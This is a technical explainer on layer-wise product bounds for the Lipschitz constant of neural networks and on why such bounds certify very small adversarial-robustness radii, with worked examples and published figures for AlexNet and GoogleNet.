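# Layer-wise product bounds on the Lipschitz constant of neural networks, and why they certify so little robustness

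## What does a Lipschitz constant guarantee about a classifier?

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. For a neural network, it limits how far any small change to the input, including one chosen by an attacker, can move the output. The exact constant is hard to compute, but multiplying the constants of the network's layers gives an upper bound and takes little computation. For networks trained in the ordinary way, this product is usually too large to give a useful guarantee.

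An image classifier takes the pixel values as a list of numbers x and computes one score, the logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. Softmax usually then converts the logits into probabilities, but it keeps their order, so it doesn't change the prediction. The margin is the highest logit minus the second highest. If a network gives a photograph logits of 8 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and less than 3 for every other class, it predicts "cat" with a margin of 5.

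An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to the input that makes the classifier predict a wrong class. The literature mostly measures the size of δ with one of two norms. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one grey level on the usual 0-255 scale is 1/255, or about 0.0039. Changing one value by one grey level has size 1/255 in both norms. Changing all 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image by one grey level still has l-infinity size 1/255, but its l2 size is 28 times as large.

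Write f(x) for the list of logits at x. The global Lipschitz constant L, for the l2 norm, is the smallest number that satisfies

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. The local Lipschitz constant is the smallest number that does so for pairs within a neighbourhood of one input. It varies from input to input and never exceeds the global constant. Any number larger than L satisfies the inequality too, so an upper bound can stand in for the exact constant and the guarantee stays valid, only weaker. An estimate that might fall below L gives no guarantee at all.

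### Certificates and attacks

A certificate is a proof about one input. It typically shows that no perturbation with l-infinity norm below a stated ε can change the label the network predicts for that input (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018, *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*). The certified radius is the distance within which the proof holds.

Surviving an attack is weaker evidence of robustness than a guarantee. An attack searches, usually using the network's gradients, for a perturbation within a fixed size limit that produces a wrong prediction. Finding one proves that the network is not robust at that input, but when an attack fails, a better one may still succeed. More advanced attacks have quickly broken many heuristic defences, a number Wong and colleagues call "distressingly large". Attacks can greatly overestimate robustness even on a well-studied problem. *Scaling up the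 randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compares two attacks on a classifier for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, that had undergone adversarial training, which means learning from attacked images. Projected gradient descent, the standard gradient-based attack, and the paper's own attack gave robustness estimates over 22% apart.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020), a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, defines robust accuracy as the share of inputs on which the classifier predicts the correct class under every allowed perturbation. Computing it exactly is intractable in general, and for perturbations within a norm ball it is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Attacks give an upper bound, since every input they fail to break counts as robust. Certificates give a lower bound, the certified accuracy,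 which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a proof of robustness exists at the stated radius. Certificates often underestimate robustness significantly, especially for networks not trained with certification in mind, so a low certified accuracy can mean either a fragile network or a weak proof. For this reason, the leaderboard reports only the upper bound, which it computes with a set of four attacks called AutoAttack.

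A certificate covers every attack within its perturbation limit, including attacks nobody has invented yet, but nothing outside that limit. For example, *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) reports a robust error of 5.8% on MNIST, which holds against any attack that respects the l-infinity limit. No useful classifier can have a certificate at every input, because some inputs are always arbitrarily close to the boundary between two classes unless the model is entirely degenerate, as Leino, Wang and Fredrikson point out in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021).

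### From the constant to a radius

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proves that no perturbation with l2 length below margin / (√2 · L) can change a correct prediction. This follows almost directly from the definition of L. Let p be the logit of the predicted class and q the logit of any other class, and let a perturbation δ change them by Δp and Δq.

1. By the definition of L, the squared changes of all the logits add up to at most L²‖δ‖². Two of them cannot add up to more, so Δp² + Δq² ≤ L²‖δ‖².
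2. For any two numbers, (Δp − Δq)² ≤ 2(Δp² + Δq²), because the right side exceeds the left by (Δp + Δq)², which is never negative. Hence |Δp − Δq| ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖. The difference of two logits has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2 · L.
3. Before the perturbation, p − q was at least the margin. Afterwards it is at least margin − √2 · L · ‖δ‖, which is positive as long as ‖δ‖ < margin / (√2 · L).
4. Nothing in the argument depends on which rival class q belongs to, so the predicted class stays ahead of all of them.

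The factor √2 covers the worst case, in which the predicted logit falls by exactly as much as a rival rises. Bounding each logit separately would give 2L instead of √2 · L, which is valid but looser than necessary, because two logits cannot both change by the full amount allowed under the l2 norm, although they can under the l-infinity norm. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the general factor for the lp norm as 2^(1 − 1/p), which equals √2 for l2 and 2 for l-infinity, provided that the constant uses the same norm for inputs and logits.

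For the photograph with margin 5, L = 10 gives a certified radius of 5 / 14.14 = 0.354. This guarantees, for example, that changing a single pixel value by up to 90 grey levels cannot change the predicted class. If L = 1,000, the radius is 0.0035, which is less than one grey level in a single pixel value. An ordinary image file with eight bits per value cannot store a change that small, so among such images the certificate covers only the original.

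A sharper version avoids the factor √2 by bounding each difference of logits directly. Leino and colleagues call the Lipschitz constant of such a difference the margin Lipschitz constant. The certified radius is then the smallest value, over all rival classes, of the logit difference divided by its own constant. When the last layer is a matrix, each logit comes from one row of that matrix. Tsuzuku and colleagues use this to bound the margin Lipschitz constant with little extra computation, multiplying the Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers by the length of the difference between the two rows.

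The sharper version can certify a much larger radius. Suppose there are two classes and the last layer's weight matrix has rows (3, 1) and (3, −1). The matrix can stretch a vector by a factor of up to 4.24, so the general version multiplies this by √2 and uses 6 for the last layer. The sharper version uses the length of the difference between the rows, (0, 2), which is 2, so it certifies three times the radius. The first component, 3, is the same in both rows, so it changes both logits by the same amount and cannot affect which is larger. The sharper version is never worse than the general one, because the length of the difference between two rows is at most √2 times the matrix's largest stretch factor.

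The same reasoning works with a local constant, but the certified radius cannot extend beyond the neighbourhood where that constant holds. Leaving out the factor √2 common to all the certificates, Tsuzuku and colleagues order four quantities, each at most as large as the next: the margin divided by a computed upper bound, the margin divided by the true global constant, the margin divided by the local constant, and the length of the smallest adversarial perturbation. When a certificate falls far short of the smallest perturbation that an attack can find, the bound may be loose, or the network may be much steeper elsewhere than near the input.

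### Only the ratio of constant to margin matters

A Lipschitz constant alone does not show how robust a classifier is. Multiplying the weights and biases of the last layer by 1/100 shrinks every logit by the same factor, so the order of the classes and every prediction stay the same. The margin falls from 5 to 0.05 and L falls from 1,000 to 10, so the certified radius stays at 0.0035. The network is exactly as robust as before, although its softmax probabilities now make it look far less confident.

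The certified radius is margin / (√2 · L), so it depends only on the ratio of L to the margin. In the worked example this ratio is 2 for the network with radius 0.354 and 200 for the one with radius 0.0035. A network has a single global constant but a different margin on each input, so the constant in effect sets the minimum margin needed to certify a given radius. With L = 10, a radius of 0.141 requires a margin of about 2.0, and the certified accuracy at that radius is the share of test images on which the correct class leads by more than this. With L = 1,000, the required margin is about 200.

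### Which radii are useful

Researchers test robustness at conventional radii. Leino and colleagues certify at l2 radii of 0.3 and 1.58 on MNIST and 36/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, and say that earlier work commonly used these values. Croce and colleagues attack CIFAR-10 classifiers with an l-infinity budget of 8/255 and an l2 budget of 0.5. They take these thresholds from the literature, where researchers choose them so that the true label should stay the same throughout the allowed range. A certificate that reaches such a radius is useful because it settles whether any perturbation within a commonly tested budget can change the classifier's prediction on that input.

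In pixels, the l2 settings are modest. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and an l2 change of 36/255 can alter one of them by 36 grey levels or 1,296 of them by one level each. On MNIST, a radius of 1.58 leaves room to turn two pixels from black to white, but not three. The margin certificate converts each setting into a demand on the network, with L measured in l2 throughout:

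| Data set | Setting | l2 radius needed | Largest L / margin that suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | l2, 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| MNIST | l2, 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 36/255 | 0.141 | 5.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.41 |

At a margin of 5, certifying a radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10 requires a Lipschitz constant of at most about 25, and certifying a radius of 1.58 on MNIST requires one of at most about 2.2.

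The last row of the table depends on a conversion between norms. If every one of n values changes by ε, the change has l-infinity size ε and l2 length √n · ε. For CIFAR-10, √3,072 is about 55.4, so a change within the l-infinity budget of 8/255 can have l2 length 1.74, about twelve times 36/255. An l2 certificate covers the whole l-infinity budget only if its radius reaches 1.74. An l2 certificate of 36/255 guarantees an l-infinity radius of only 36/55.4 = 0.65 grey levels, so it does not exclude an attack that shifts every value in the image by one level. A constant measured directly in the l-infinity norm, with the factor 2, avoids the conversion but has to be bounded separately.

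The 8/255 target is disputed. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack at this strength is unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors identify the altered images almost perfectly, and that results on images as small as CIFAR-10's do not carry over well to higher resolutions. Croce and colleagues regard robustness to small changes within a norm as necessary but not sufficient. The dispute has little bearing on the l2 radius of 36/255, the least demanding setting in the table, and none on a certificate smaller than one grey level, which fails by any of these standards.

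## How is the product bound computed?

The margin certificates require an upper bound on L. The product bound is computed from the network's weights alone, so a single calculation covers every input. Computing L exactly is impractical because the problem is NP-hard even for a two-layer ReLU network, as Scaman and Virmaux (2018) prove in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*.

### Why the constants multiply

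A feed-forward network passes its input through a chain of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. Suppose a layer f has Lipschitz constant L_f, and the next layer g has constant L_g. For any two inputs x and x′,

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))‖ ≤ L_g · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L_g · L_f · ‖x − x′‖.

The left inequality applies the definition of L_g to the points f(x) and f(x′), and the right one applies the definition of L_f to x and x′. The two layers together therefore have a Lipschitz constant of at most L_g · L_f, and repeating the argument extends the bound to any number of layers. The argument only requires using the same norm for the output of f and the input of g.

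In the simplest networks, each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a list of numbers b called the bias, and applies an activation function to each resulting value. The most common activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The bias cancels when two outputs are subtracted, since (Wx + b) − (Wx′ + b) = W(x − x′). The constant of the linear part is therefore the operator norm ‖W‖, the most that W can stretch a vector. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so its constant is 1. For a network with weight matrices W_1 to W_K, this gives

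L ≤ ‖W_K‖ · … · ‖W_2‖ · ‖W_1‖.

If three layers have norms 2, 3 and 1.5, the product is 9. At a margin of 5, the certified radius is 5 / (√2 · 9) ≈ 0.39.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues stated this bound in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which also showed that imperceptible perturbations can fool deep image classifiers. Scaman and Virmaux know of no earlier upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a neural network. Szegedy and colleagues stressed that a large product does not prove that adversarial perturbations exist, and they suggested penalising the norm of each layer during training.

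The formula assumes that every activation function has a constant of at most 1. The constant of an activation function that works on each value separately is its steepest slope. In *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, Luo (2025) derives a constant of 1 for ReLU, tanh and softplus (a smooth version of ReLU), and 1/4 for the S-shaped sigmoid. Scaman and Virmaux list sigmoid with a constant of 1, which keeps the bound valid but makes it four times larger than necessary for every sigmoid layer. GELU, the usual activation function in transformers, has a constant of about 1.13, so leaving it out of the product makes the bound too small. Twelve GELU layers contribute a factor of about 4.3.

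### Dense layers

A dense layer connects every input value to every output value, so its weight matrix has no special structure. For the l2 norm, the operator norm of a matrix is its spectral norm, the largest singular value. The standard way to compute it is power iteration:

1. Start with a random vector v of length 1.
2. Multiply v by W and then by the transpose of W.
3. Rescale the result to length 1 and use it as the new v.
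4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the length of Wv stops changing. That length is the spectral norm.

This works because each round multiplies the part of v along the direction W stretches most by a larger factor than any other part, so v gradually turns towards that direction. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (3, −1), which served as a last layer in the earlier example, has spectral norm √18, or 4.243. If v starts as a unit vector with two equal components, Wv has length 3.162. After one round the length is 4.220, and after two it is 4.242. v converges quickly here because the other singular value is only a third as large. When the two largest singular values are close together, the method needs many more rounds.

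The estimates approach the spectral norm from below, because W cannot stretch a vector of length 1 to a length greater than ‖W‖. A product of estimates that have not converged can therefore be slightly too small to be an upper bound, which matters when the product is used to certify a network's predictions.

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. It can be computed without the iteration and is never smaller than the spectral norm, but it can be much larger. For the 1,024-by-1,024 identity matrix, which leaves every input unchanged, the Frobenius norm is 32 and the spectral norm is 1.

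### Convolutions

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. The image usually has several channels, such as red, green and blue at the input, and the layer mixes them. A convolution is linear, so a matrix can represent it, but the matrix is far larger than the kernel. A layer with a 3-by-3 kernel, 64 input channels and 64 output channels has 36,864 weights. For a 32-by-32 image, its matrix has 65,536 rows and 65,536 columns, which is more than four billion entries.

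The Fourier transform breaks this problem into small pieces by writing each channel as a sum of wave patterns with different frequencies. If the kernel wraps around at the edges of the image, the layer keeps each wave's frequency and only rescales the wave, shifts it and mixes the channels. Each frequency therefore has its own 64-by-64 matrix, and the layer's spectral norm is the largest spectral norm among these matrices. The grid has 1,024 frequencies, but for real-valued images most come in mirrored pairs, so it is enough to check 544. *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (Margaryan and Hamelryck, 2026) describes layers that store their weights directly in this form, so that the exact norm takes very little extra computation.

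Most networks pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping around. The Fourier method still gives a valid upper bound for these networks if it uses a slightly larger grid. A zero-padded convolution is equivalent to filling the extra input cells of that grid with zeros, applying a wraparound convolution, and discarding the extra outputs. Adding zeros doesn't change distances, and discarding outputs can't increase them.

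The formula changes again when the kernel moves by more than one pixel at a time. With a step, or stride, of Δ pixels, groups of Δ² frequencies become indistinguishable in the output. Szegedy and colleagues place the matrices of each group side by side and take the norm of the combined matrix. Their formula then divides by Δ², but the correct divisor is Δ. For example, a layer that keeps only every Δ-th pixel in each direction has norm 1, because an image that is zero at all the discarded pixels keeps its length, but the printed formula gives 1/Δ. They applied the formula to AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier whose first convolution has a stride of 4 and whose other convolutions have a stride of 1. If their calculation contained the same error, the first convolution's factor in their product would be four times too small.

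Scaman and Virmaux avoid Fourier transforms altogether by running power iteration without ever writing down the matrix. They use automatic differentiation, the tool with which deep-learning software computes gradients. For a layer f(v) = Wv + b, define

g(v) = ½ · ‖f(v) − f(0)‖².

Subtracting f(0) removes the bias, so g(v) is half the squared length of Wv. Its gradient is WᵀWv, the product computed in each round of power iteration, so each round takes one forward and one backward pass through the layer. The method works for any linear layer, with any stride or padding.

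A common shortcut reshapes the kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel, 64 by 576 in the example, and uses that matrix's spectral norm R in place of the layer's norm. R measures how strongly the layer can respond at a single position, but the layer responds at every position at once. With stride 1, a k-by-k kernel uses most pixels k² times. The squared lengths of all the patches it reads add up to at most k² times the squared length of the image, so the layer's norm is at most k · R. The norm is also at least R, because a unit-length image that is zero outside one patch can produce a response of length R at that patch's position.

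The shortcut therefore gives a lower bound on the layer's norm, so a product of such values is not a certificate. A 3-by-3 averaging filter, with all nine weights equal to 1/9, shows the full gap. With wraparound edges it leaves a uniformly grey image unchanged, so its norm is 1, but R is only 1/3. Over five such layers, the product of the R values is too small by a factor of 243. Multiplying R by k gives a valid, though often loose, upper bound.

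### Normalisation and pooling

In a trained network, batch normalisation subtracts a stored mean from each channel, divides by a stored standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. Only the division and the scale affect distances, so the Lipschitz constant for one channel is the absolute value of the scale divided by the standard deviation. (Software adds a small number to the variance first, to avoid dividing by zero.) The layer's constant is the largest over all channels. A channel with scale 1 and standard deviation 0.01 therefore makes the layer's constant at least 100.

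When batch normalisation directly follows a convolution or a dense layer, merging the two often removes much of the factor that batch normalisation contributes to the product bound. Both steps are linear, so one matrix can replace them, and its norm never exceeds the product of their separate norms. Suppose a layer multiplies one channel by 10 and another by 0.1, and batch normalisation then multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each step has norm 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave the input unchanged, so the merged matrix has norm 1. Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, merge neighbouring linear layers before they compute any bound.

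Some older networks use contrast normalisation instead, which divides a vector x by (ε + ‖x‖²)^γ. Szegedy and colleagues bound its Lipschitz constant by ε^(−γ) for γ between 0.5 and 1. The division enlarges differences most when the input is close to zero. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.5, this bound is 10.

Pooling layers shrink an image by summarising small windows of it. Average pooling is linear, so the methods for convolutions apply to it. Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each window. Szegedy and colleagues claim that max-pooling never increases distances, because each output is a copy of one input value, and Scaman and Virmaux also give it a Lipschitz constant of 1. This is correct when the windows do not overlap, because each input value can then appear in the output at most once, so the output cannot change by more than the input does. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional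 Neural Networks* (Zou, Balan and Singh, 2018) gives the example of max-pooling over separate pairs, which turns the signal (1, 3, 4, 2, 1, 5, 6, 7) into (3, 4, 5, 7).

The claim fails when windows overlap. With 3-by-3 windows and a stride of 2, neighbouring windows share a row or a column of pixels, and a pixel where a shared row crosses a shared column lies in four windows. If it is the brightest pixel in all four, the layer copies it into four outputs. Brightening it by d then raises each of those outputs by d, so the layer's output moves by an l2 distance of √(4d²) = 2d.

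The constant is exactly 2, because no larger expansion is possible. The maximum of a window cannot change by more than the largest change inside that window, so its squared change is at most the sum of the squared changes there. Summing over all windows counts each pixel at most four times, so the squared output change is at most four times the squared input change. Pintore and Després work through an even smaller layer, with a 3-by-3 image, 2-by-2 windows and a stride of 1, where the centre pixel lies in all four windows.

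AlexNet has three pooling layers with 3-by-3 windows and a stride of 2, so a valid product must include a factor of 2 for each layer, or 8 in total. Omitting these factors would make every certified radius eight times larger than the bound justifies.

### Networks with branches

Many networks are not simple chains. They split a signal, process the parts separately and combine them again. AutoLip, the algorithm that Scaman and Virmaux introduce, extends the product bound to such networks. It works on the computation graph, the record of elementary operations that deep-learning software uses to calculate gradients. The input has bound 1. For each later operation g_k, the algorithm takes the operations i whose results g_k uses and computes

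L_k = sum over i of (largest slope of g_k with respect to input i) · L_i.

For operations with several inputs and outputs, "slope" means the operator norm of the matrix of partial derivatives. The value for the last operation is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. In a chain, every operation has one input, so the sum has a single term and AutoLip gives the ordinary product.

Scaman and Virmaux illustrate the procedure with the function ln(1 + e^(x/2)) + |x/2 − ω sin x|, where ω is a positive constant. The term x/2 has bound 1/2. The logarithmic term is softplus applied to x/2, and softplus has slope at most 1, so the logarithmic term also has bound 1/2. Inside the absolute value, x/2 contributes 1/2 and ω sin x contributes ω, for a sum of 1/2 + ω, which taking the absolute value doesn't change. The total is 1 + ω, which is the exact Lipschitz constant in this case because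 at large x the two terms can come arbitrarily close to their steepest slopes at the same point. But AutoLip cannot detect cancellation. For a graph that computes x + (−x), it gives a bound of 2, although the output is always 0.

Luo derives a bound of the same kind by multiplying the constants along every path from input to output and adding the products. Luo presents this as new and describes Scaman and Virmaux's work as limited to sequential networks, but expanding the sums in their AutoLip algorithm gives the same total.

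Branches appear most often in residual networks, which consist of blocks of the form x + φ(x), where a shortcut carries the input x past the layers that compute φ. If φ has constant c, the block's constant is at most 1 + c. Twenty blocks with c = 1 give a bound of 2^20, about a million, even though no branch on its own increases distances. Counting paths gives the same number. The signal can take the shortcut or the branch in each block, so there are 2^20 paths, each contributing 1 to the bound. With c = 0.1, the bound for twenty blocks is only about 6.7.

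The bound for a residual block x + φ(x) is 1 + c, where c is the Lipschitz constant of φ, but the block's true constant can be smaller. If φ(x) = x, the block doubles its input and the bound of 2 is exact. If φ(x) = −x/2, the block halves its input, so its true constant is 0.5, but the bound is 1.5.

Some networks concatenate the outputs of two branches instead of adding them. Luo shows that, for the l2 norm, the Lipschitz constant of the combined output is at most √(a² + b²), where a and b are the constants of the branches. This is tighter than the bound a + b from a direct application of AutoLip. If both branches have constant 1, the bound falls from 2 to about 1.41.

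Zou and colleagues find the plain product too loose for networks that send features to the output from several layers, as scattering networks do. They instead solve a linear program that divides each layer's output change between the features that leave the network there and the signal that continues to the next layer. Their "Lipschitz bound" limits squared distances, so its square root is the number to compare with L.

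### Self-attention has no finite global constant

The method fails for dot-product self-attention, a layer used in transformers. This layer takes a list of vectors, called tokens, which may represent words or patches of an image. For each token, it computes scores by taking the dot product of that token's query vector with the key vector of every token in the list. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output for the token is the weighted average of all the tokens' value vectors. Queries, keys and values are all linear functions of the tokens.

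The difficulty is that a score multiplies one part of the input by another. The slope of a product a · b with respect to a is b, so it has no upper limit if b can be arbitrarily large. AutoLip would therefore give infinity. Softmax keeps the weights between 0 and 1, but this does not solve the problem, as a small example shows. Let the tokens be three single numbers, s, t and −t, and let queries, keys and values all equal the tokens. The output for the token s is

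(s · e^(s²) + t · e^(st) − t · e^(−st)) / (e^(s²) + e^(st) + e^(−st)).

At s = 0 all three weights are 1/3 and the output is 0. The slope with respect to s there is (1 + 2t²) / 3, which grows without limit as t increases. It is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. A tiny increase in s shifts weight from −t to t, and the further apart these two values are, the more the average moves.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in 2021 that standard dot-product self-attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant. Luo's review lists this result along with finite bounds for inputs of limited size. One of these, from Castin and colleagues, grows for large inputs with the square of the permitted size and with the square root of the number of tokens. A transformer can therefore have a finite product bound if something limits the size of the inputs to its attention layers. Restricting pixel values to between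 0 and 1 does this when the earlier layers have finite constants, and a normalisation layer placed just before attention can do it too.

### The product in the l-infinity norm

The proof that constants multiply holds for any norm, so the method can also certify l-infinity radii directly. Only the layer constants change. If each input value changes by at most 1, an output value changes most when every input changes by the full 1, with the same sign as its weight. The output then changes by the sum of the absolute weights in its row of the matrix, so the l-infinity operator norm is the largest of these row sums. For the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (3, −1), it is 4.

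The ℓ∞ operator norm is easier to compute than the spectral norm because it needs no iteration. For a convolution, it is at most the largest sum of absolute kernel weights that feed into one output channel. Max-pooling does not increase the bound, even with overlapping windows, because copying a value several times does not increase the largest change.

Row sums, however, grow with the width of the layer. For example, a layer with N inputs and N outputs might have random weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/N, a common starting point for training ReLU networks. The average absolute weight is then about 1.13/√N, so the absolute values in a row add up to about 1.13 · √N, which is 36 for N = 1,024. The spectral norm is about 2√2, or 2.83, at any large width.

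This difference compounds across layers. In ten such layers, doubling the width leaves the l2 product almost unchanged but multiplies the l-infinity product by 32. It can therefore be better to compute the l2 product and multiply it by √N, which gives a valid l-infinity bound. The factor √N comes from converting the input norm, as in the CIFAR-10 conversion. Converting the output norm adds no further factor, because no single output value can change by more than the l2 length of the whole output change. The table compares the two methods for random layers of width 1,024, where √N is 32. The last column uses the typical row sum of 36.1, and the largest row sum in each layer would be slightly higher.

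| Layers | l2 product | l-infinity bound converted from l2 | l-infinity product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.83 | 91 | 36 |
| 2 | 8 | 256 | 1,300 |
| 5 | 181 | 5,800 | 61 million |
| 10 | 32,768 | 1.0 million | 3.8 × 10^15 |

For a single layer, the direct calculation gives the smaller l-infinity bound. For two or more layers, conversion gives the smaller one, because it applies the factor √N only once, while the direct product includes a factor for each layer that grows with √N.

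## How large is the product on trained networks, and what radius does it certify?

On AlexNet the product is about 800,000, and the radius it certifies is hundreds of times smaller than a change of one grey level in one pixel value. AlexNet sorts photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into 1,000 classes. Szegedy and colleagues calculated a norm for each of its eight weight layers. The five convolutions have norms of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and the three dense layers have norms of 3.12, 4 and 4. The geometric mean of these norms is only about 5.5, but the product of all eight is about 790,000.

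### The radius for AlexNet

Take an image that AlexNet classifies with a margin of 10. This is a confident prediction, because softmax turns a lead of 10 into a probability about 22,000 times that of the runner-up. The certified radius is

10 / (√2 · 792,792) ≈ 8.9 × 10^-6.

The size of this radius in grey levels depends on the input scale. Szegedy and colleagues ran their attacks on pixel values between 0 and 1. If their norms assume the same scale, the radius is about 1/440 of a grey level in a single pixel value. If the network instead takes pixel values from 0 to 255, the radius is 8.9 × 10^-6 of a grey level, which is 255 times smaller. In both cases the certificate covers no eight-bit image except the original. On the 0-1 scale, certifying a change of one grey level in one pixel value would require a margin of about 4,400.

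The true product is probably larger. The published norms cover only convolutional and dense layers, so they omit the factor of 8 for AlexNet's three overlapping max-pooling layers. The first convolution's norm may also be four times too small, because of the error in the printed stride formula. With both corrections, the product is 2.5 × 10^7 and the radius falls to 2.8 × 10^-7.

The sharper certificate still gives a very small radius. It replaces the last layer's contribution, √2 · 4 = 5.7, with the length of the difference between two rows of the last weight matrix. Even if this length were only 1, the uncorrected radius would grow to just 5 × 10^-5, about 1/80 of a grey level, because the other seven layers have a product of almost 200,000.

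The perturbations that fool AlexNet are much larger. For each image, Szegedy and colleagues used a numerical optimiser to look for the smallest change that would make the network predict a chosen wrong class, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They found a barely visible change for every image they tried. For 64 randomly chosen images, all altered so that the network classified them as "ostrich", they report an average distortion of 0.0065.

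"Intriguing properties of neural networks" defines distortion for MNIST as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, and its AlexNet figure of 0.0065 makes sense only if it uses the same definition. An AlexNet input of 227 × 227 pixels in three colours has 154,587 values, so a root-mean-square change of 0.0065, or 1.7 grey levels per value, has l2 length 2.6. If 0.0065 were the l2 length, changing a single pixel value by two grey levels would exceed it, and it is hard to believe that so small a change typically makes AlexNet label a photograph an ostrich. An experiment by Zou and colleagues also supports the larger length. They moved 50 images in the direction in which AlexNet's features change fastest, and the label changed at l2 distances of order 1,000 on the 0-255 scale, or about 4 on the 0-1 scale.

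The attacks therefore succeed at roughly 290,000 times the certified radius, and neither the product bound nor the attack shows whether there are errors at distances in between. Some of the 64 images may have adversarial neighbours closer than 2.6, because the optimiser only approximates the minimum distance and had to reach one particular class.

Certifying a radius of 2.6 with this product would require a margin of 2.9 million. At a margin of 10, certifying an l2 radius of 0.5 would require reducing the product to at most 14, which over eight layers means a typical norm of 1.4 per layer instead of 5.5.

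### Why published values for AlexNet differ

Published products for AlexNet range from 2.51 × 10^3 (Zou and colleagues) to 3.62 × 10^7 (Scaman and Virmaux), a factor of about 14,000. They differ partly because "AlexNet" names an architecture, and each training run produces different weights. Scaman and Virmaux give this as the reason their value differs from that of Szegedy and colleagues.

Their value is 46 times as large, but over eight layers that takes norms only 61% higher on average. The stride error in the earlier value may account for a factor of 4, which would leave a factor of 11, or 36% per layer. At a margin of 10, their product certifies a radius of 2 × 10^-7 on whatever input scale their network uses.

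The low value from Zou and colleagues mostly reflects a different quantity in different units. The table sets their norms beside the earlier ones.

| Layer | Szegedy and colleagues | Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 2.75 | 0.26 |
| Convolution 2 | 10 | 6.8 |
| Convolution 3 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Convolution 4 | 7.5 | 13.4 |
| Convolution 5 | 11 | 16.1 |
| Dense layers | 3.12, 4, 4 | left out |
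| Product | 7.9 × 10^5 | 2.5 × 10^3 |

Zou and colleagues study the network as a feature extractor and stop after the last convolution. Their product bounds how much the features can change, so it cannot be used in the margin certificate, which needs a bound on the logits. Their version of AlexNet also omits the original's response normalisation.

Their pixel values run from 0 to 255. On that scale, one grey level is a change of 1 instead of 1/255, so the same network has a Lipschitz constant 255 times smaller. Its robustness is the same, because every perturbation is also 255 times longer. On the 0-1 scale, their product is 6.4 × 10^5 for the five convolutions alone. The norms of the five convolutions of Szegedy and colleagues multiply to 15,900, so if those norms were computed on the 0-1 scale, the order of the two results reverses.

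Nearly all of the remaining difference lies in the first layer, whose norm depends on the choice of units. The product over convolutions 2 to 5 is 5,800 in one network and 9,600 in the other. Adding three dense layers with the norms that Szegedy and colleagues found would bring the converted product of Zou and colleagues to about 3.2 × 10^7, close to the value from Scaman and Virmaux. This check is rough because it applies norms from one set of weights to another, but it suggests that the low figure does not indicate an unusually stable AlexNet. A published Lipschitz bound is hard to interpret without its input scale and the layer at which the calculation stops.

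### Growth with depth

GoogleNet, a deeper image classifier, has smaller layer norms than AlexNet but a far larger product. Zou and colleagues split it into 21 layers, counting each of its nine branching modules as two. The largest norm is 7.6, less than half of AlexNet's largest, and the typical norm is about 4.1, but the product over all 21 layers is 9.67 × 10^12.

This figure, too, bounds the features on the 0-255 scale. If one more layer, with norm 1, turned the features into logits, a margin of 10 would certify a radius of 7 × 10^-13 grey levels. Single-precision numbers between 64 and 128 are 7.6 × 10^-6 apart, so they cannot represent such a small change to a pixel value in that range. The certificate is mathematically valid, but it covers no other input that the software could receive by changing such a value.

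AlexNet and GoogleNet differ in many ways besides depth. Scaman and Virmaux isolate the effect of depth better by training networks with 4, 5, 7 and 10 layers in each of two families. One is dense ReLU networks with 20 units per layer, trained to reproduce a smooth random function of two variables. The other is convolutional networks trained on MNIST, which contain only convolutions and ReLUs, so their products are not missing any pooling factors.

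For a network with two inputs, a fine grid over the input plane gives a very good approximation of the true Lipschitz constant. A grid is impossible for the MNIST networks, so Scaman and Virmaux looked for steep points with simulated annealing, a randomised search method that gives only a lower bound on the constant.

| Layers | Dense: product | Dense: steepest slope found | Ratio | MNIST: product | MNIST: steepest slope found | Ratio |
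|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 6.6 | 5 | 174 | 25.5 | 7 |
| 5 | 134 | 7.1 | 19 | 790 | 22.2 | 36 |
| 7 | 295 | 6.5 | 45 | 12,141 | 43.6 | 280 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 | 1,100 | 4.5 million | 107.8 | 42,000 |

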